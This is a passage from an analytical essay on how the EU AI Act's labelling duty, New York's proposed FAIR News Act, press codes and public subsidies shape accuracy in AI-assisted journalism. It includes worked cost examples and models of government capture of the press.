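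IPSO's penalties are usually small. It can require a correction or make the outlet publish its ruling. In September 2026 it upheld a complaint against Press Gazette, which had left out a person's rebuttal of a serious allegation (Tobitt, 2026, *IPSO complaint against Press Gazette upheld over alleged sex offence admission*). Publishing such a ruling is embarrassing for a publication that reports on other people's mistakes, but probably less so for one whose readers don't follow press regulation.

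Chris Goodall complained to IPSO that a Daily Mail piece about wind power contained 15 mistakes. The case took nearly a year, and the newspaper had to change one sentence. Goodall gives only his side of the dispute in *Climate misinformation and press regulation*, which appears on the website of a group that campaigns for tougher regulation. IPSO may have had good reasons to reject the other 14 points. But even a justified correction does little good after a year, since many readers will have forgotten the article.

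Suppose a complaint under a press code takes ten hours of staff time at $60 an hour, and one error in 50 leads to a complaint. If 5% of drafts contain errors, complaints cost the outlet 60 cents per draft. That would rarely decide whether it paid $30 to have a draft checked. Codes probably matter more because they influence what journalists regard as normal care, which courts may also consider. Codes have neither effect on anonymous content farms, which don't join regulators.

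### The European duty to label AI text

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required publishers to say when AI has generated or altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Publishers don't need a label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, health, consumer safety, science and local government. In one of its examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision, and the summary needs a label unless someone reviews it.

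Under the guidelines, a review counts only if someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks its facts. Correcting the spelling, having a second AI system review the text or approving it at a glance doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. Outlets that rely on the exception should also publish the name or role of whoever is responsible, with contact details, which gives readers and potential claimants someone to approach.

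The guidelines' legal status changed during 2026. In July the European Commission (2026) approved a draft and said that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted. As of its 5 November update, the page offered the English text and 22 translations. The duty to label comes from the Act and never depended on the guidelines.

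The exception lets an outlet either pay for a check or label the article and accept any lost income. Suppose again that exposed errors cost the outlet an average of $20 for each article it doesn't check.

| | Label loses $2 of income per article | Label loses $15 of income per article |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of publishing unchecked with a label | $22 | $35 |
| Cost of checking and publishing without a label | $30 | $30 |
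| Cheaper legal choice | Label | Check |

The law therefore improves accuracy most where readers dislike AI labels. If readers got used to them, labelling would cost outlets almost nothing, and the exception would give them little reason to check. The experiments on labels found mostly small losses of trust and didn't establish how much income outlets could lose, so it's hard to say which column is more accurate.

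An outlet might also break the law by publishing unchecked drafts without a label. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A local newspaper with a turnover of €1 million could face a fine of up to €30,000. If it publishes 3,000 AI articles a year, labelling them all would cost $6,000, based on the first column of the table. Treating a euro as a dollar, a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine each year would make labelling worthwhile. Checking them all would cost $30,000 more than doing nothing, so it would only just be worthwhile if the maximum fine were certain.

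National authorities enforce the duty, and anyone may complain to them. Undisclosed AI text may become easier to detect because the Act also requires AI companies to build machine-readable marks into their systems' output. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A mark would help only if it survived copying and editing, and it would not show whether the text was true.

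The EU labelling exception depends on whether someone checked the text, not on whether it is accurate. At the Sacramento Bee, reporters read the AI-produced version of their own article and still missed an error. An outlet in the EU that did the same would probably not need a label. The labelling duty also leaves out much of what readers now see, because the guidelines exempt a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the person who asked for it. A newspaper must therefore label an unreviewed AI summary on its website, but a chatbot's text summary of the same article needs no label under this rule, however many people request one.

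Journalists' organisations objected to parts of the plan while the Commission was preparing it. The EBU (2026), an association of European public broadcasters, asked for proportionate labelling standards because its members already accept editorial responsibility for what they publish. *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen* (2026), from the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists, calls proposed rules on documenting human review a direct interference with editorial freedom. A regulator with access to records of who changed which draft, and why, could learn a lot about a journalistic investigation.

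The voluntary code of practice that followed in June 2026 addressed much of this objection. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that media companies signing the code may rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. This saves careful newsrooms a lot of paperwork, but it also means the exception is only as strict as those procedures are in practice. Several newsroom leaders interviewed for the Reuters Institute said human oversight was already under strain.

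### New York's bill and the First Amendment

As of October 2026, no American state had a law on how newsrooms use AI, according to *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion article from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes such laws. The bill closest to becoming law is the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), or FAIR News Act, which both chambers passed in June 2026. It covers news, weather, traffic, sports and entertainment reports in any medium, and requires a conspicuous notice at the top of content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created".

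Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto the bill, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). She appears not to have decided yet. If she signs it, it will take effect 60 days later.

New York Governor Hochul recently vetoed a related bill (Clark, 2026), which would have made AI systems warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reports that she thought it was too broad because it also covered artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, which might violate free-speech protections. The veto is a weak guide to what she will do with the FAIR News Act. That act doesn't cover fiction, but it regulates journalism, which the US Constitution protects especially strongly.

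The bill exempts only content that is eligible for copyright registration. American copyright requires human authorship, so the exemption depends on how much a person contributed to the writing. The European exception depends on whether a person checked the facts, so the same article can be exempt under one rule but not the other.

| What the editor does with an AI draft | Label in the EU | Label in New York, if the bill becomes law |
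|---|---|---|
| Publishes it unread | Yes | Yes |
| Confirms every fact and changes nothing | No | Probably yes |
| Rewrites much of it without checking any facts | Yes | Probably no |

The New York rule would reward an editor for rewriting a draft but not for calling the people mentioned in it to check its accuracy. Earlier versions of the bill required human oversight of AI systems, which might have affected accuracy more directly, but legislators removed those provisions. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* suggests the bill may have little practical effect, since nearly everything stations broadcast is eligible for copyright protection.

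The association still opposes the bill, mainly because liability would depend on the tool an outlet used and not on the accuracy of the story. The penalties are $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The local newspaper with 3,000 subscribers in the earlier example lost about $22 when readers discovered an error. Under the bill, it could pay $5,000 for a repeat offence even if the unlabelled article were true, which is more than 200 times what it would lose through its readers for a false article with a label.

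Stations could also be liable for programmes from national suppliers, even if they didn't know the supplier had used AI. That seems harsh, but it would give stations a reason to ask suppliers whether they use AI.

The constitutional objection to requiring AI labels on news is that it compels speech. The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, because editors decide what goes into a newspaper. Governments have more freedom to require factual statements in advertising, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul has signed a law that makes advertisers label performers generated by AI. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and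 Journalism Initiative that it is misguided to treat editorial and business disclosures as the same thing. Rottman thinks singling out one technology makes news outlets take a position on a public controversy.

Requiring an outlet to publish a label is a much smaller intrusion than requiring it to publish a whole reply, and supporters could argue that the label only states how the outlet produced an article. The bill's text makes that defence harder, because it declares a government interest in preserving "human news work", which suggests that the label is meant to do more than inform readers.

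The state's attorney general, an elected politician, could demand newsroom records and ask a court to stop violations without showing that anyone had been harmed. An outlet could presumably comply by adding the label, so the court would not normally suppress the story. But the attorney general would choose which newsrooms to investigate, and might choose hostile ones. Critics warned of politically motivated cases during the debate, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

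Senator Patricia Fahy told colleagues that soon after she introduced the bill, an AI-written story wrongly reported that it had passed. The site that published the story named no source and no directors. The attorney general would find such a site much harder to penalise than a local newspaper with an office and a telephone number.

Labelling rules also tend to cost small outlets more per article. Suppose legal advice and training cost $10,000 a year. An outlet that publishes 200 articles a day would pay about 14 cents per article, and one that publishes five would pay about $5.50. The R Street Institute argues that small newsrooms, unsure what "substantially" means, would label everything or give up AI tools that help them cover council meetings. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, thinks local journalism depends on using more AI, and calls in *The AI Newsroom* for outlets to redesign their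 whole operation around it. If so, discouraging small papers from using AI would harm local journalism.

Most of the problem also seems to be at small newspapers. Russell and colleagues found far more AI text there than at large papers, and hardly any of it had a label. Exempting small outlets would therefore remove much of the law's effect. A clearer definition would be a better way to cut their costs. It could, for example, list transcription and spelling correction as uses that need no label.

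Unions support the bill because newsrooms can ignore their own AI policies. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that outlets can change these policies at will and nobody can enforce them. Rottman's alternative is to protect collective bargaining, which the Initiative says has produced the strongest AI rules in newsrooms. Outlets and their journalists negotiate those rules, so no official has to supervise them, but the rules don't help readers of newsrooms without a union.

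### Public money

Some reporting, such as the Washington Post's investigation of police shootings, benefits the public but earns its outlet little. Taxpayers can fund such work, and New York spends $30 million a year on payroll tax credits for local news outlets. If a credit covered half of an editor's pay, a $30 fact-check would cost the outlet only $15. The outlet would pay for it, because it would expect to lose $20 by not checking. This works only if the credit covers the extra hours, which it wouldn't if the editor's salary had already reached the credit's limit.

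A payroll credit treats careful and careless outlets alike, so it is a poorly targeted way to improve accuracy. Its advantage is that no official has to judge what an outlet publishes. A fund that paid only for accurate reporting would be better targeted, but outlets that relied on its grants would hesitate to investigate the organization that ran it.

### Why governments make poor judges of accuracy

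Besley and Prat's 2006 model shows how such dependence can become control. As in the simplified version described earlier, a government that wants to bury a scandal must give every outlet with the evidence as much as an exclusive is worth. In the full model, favours are also wasteful, because a helpful ruling for an owner's other business, for example, may cost the government more than the owner gains. The government can bury the story if

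number of outlets × value of an exclusive × cost of giving a favour worth $1 ≤ what silence is worth to the government.

Suppose a favour worth $1 costs the government $2 to give. With the earlier figures of $1 million for an exclusive and $5 million for silence, silencing each outlet costs $2 million, so the government can afford to silence two but not three. If a single company owned all three, the government would have to satisfy only one owner, for $2 million. Concentrated ownership therefore makes capture cheaper, and so does a fall in outlets' income. If chatbots reduced the value of an exclusive by a third, silencing an outlet would cost about $1.33 million and the government could afford to silence all three. A hundred sites that rewrite other outlets' stories would offer no protection, because they have no evidence of their own to publish.

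A power to punish inaccurate reporting would make it even cheaper for a government to capture the press. A government that could threaten each outlet with a $1 million fine for "inaccuracy" would not need to pay any of them, however many there were. The threat would most deter reports that are true but hard to prove, such as those based on confidential sources.

An honest regulator would also struggle to know the truth on the day of publication. Officials who shared the public's expectations would tend to doubt surprising reports, as readers do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, and this would give outlets a second reason to suppress such reports.

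Voters might still choose strict regulation, partly because of what they read. In *Persistent Media Bias*, Baron (2004) describes a trade-off for news outlets. Journalists accept lower pay for the freedom to slant their stories, but readers know about the slant and rely less on the news, so the outlet has to charge less for it. Suppose 20 reporters each accept $5,000 a year less, saving the outlet $100,000. If 40,000 subscribers each pay $2 less as a result, the outlet loses $80,000 in revenue and does better to tolerate the slant. With 60,000 subscribers, it would lose $120,000 and do better to forbid it.

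In Baron's model, competition doesn't remove this bias. A less biased rival can force an outlet to supervise its reporters more closely, but two competing outlets can still be more biased than a single one. AI might reduce the bias by shrinking newsrooms. If the outlet in the example had only five reporters, tolerating slant would save it just $25,000. But whoever chose or configured the AI system could then slant the news instead.

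Baron's main example is a journalist who exaggerates the dangers of genetically modified food so that people will avoid it. Suppose a food is dangerous in 20% of cases, and journalists raise the alarm in all of those and in a quarter of the safe ones. Readers see an alarm 40% of the time, and only half the alarms are justified. If readers want a ban whenever the chance of danger is at least 40%, they will support one after every alarm, twice as often as they would with unbiased news. Their scepticism doesn't prevent this, because even an alarm that they discount can be enough to make them support a ban. In the model, more bias leads citizens to choose stricter regulation.

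The same could be true of rules for the news industry. Journalists report on AI in newsrooms, and many fear for their jobs, so public support for labelling laws may partly reflect their point of view. Baron doesn't discuss this case, and the errors that Russell and colleagues found are real whatever journalists' motives for reporting them. But this possible influence is a reason to judge such laws by evidence of their effects rather than by their popularity.

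Defamation law and independent press codes avoid some of these dangers. Defamation suits usually come from the person a report harmed, not from the government, and the court considers a single statement, after it has been published, and hears evidence from both sides. The court has to decide what is true, but ministers can influence judges less easily than they can influence officials who depend on them. A press regulator can often settle a complaint by asking whether the outlet took enough care. Neither courts nor press regulators have to approve an outlet's reporting in general.

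Rich people can use the threat of a lawsuit to silence a small newspaper that can't afford to defend a true story, which is a reason to limit legal costs. A regulator funded by publishers may be too gentle with them, which is a reason to have people from outside the industry decide complaints.

Disclosure laws don't require officials to decide whether a story is true either. Under the European rule, an authority can ask whether anyone checked a treasurer's figure without deciding whether the figure was right. New York's attorney general would only have to establish how much of an article AI had written. But the attorney general could demand a newsroom's drafts to find out, and an outlet investigating the attorney general's office might fear that more than a $5,000 penalty.
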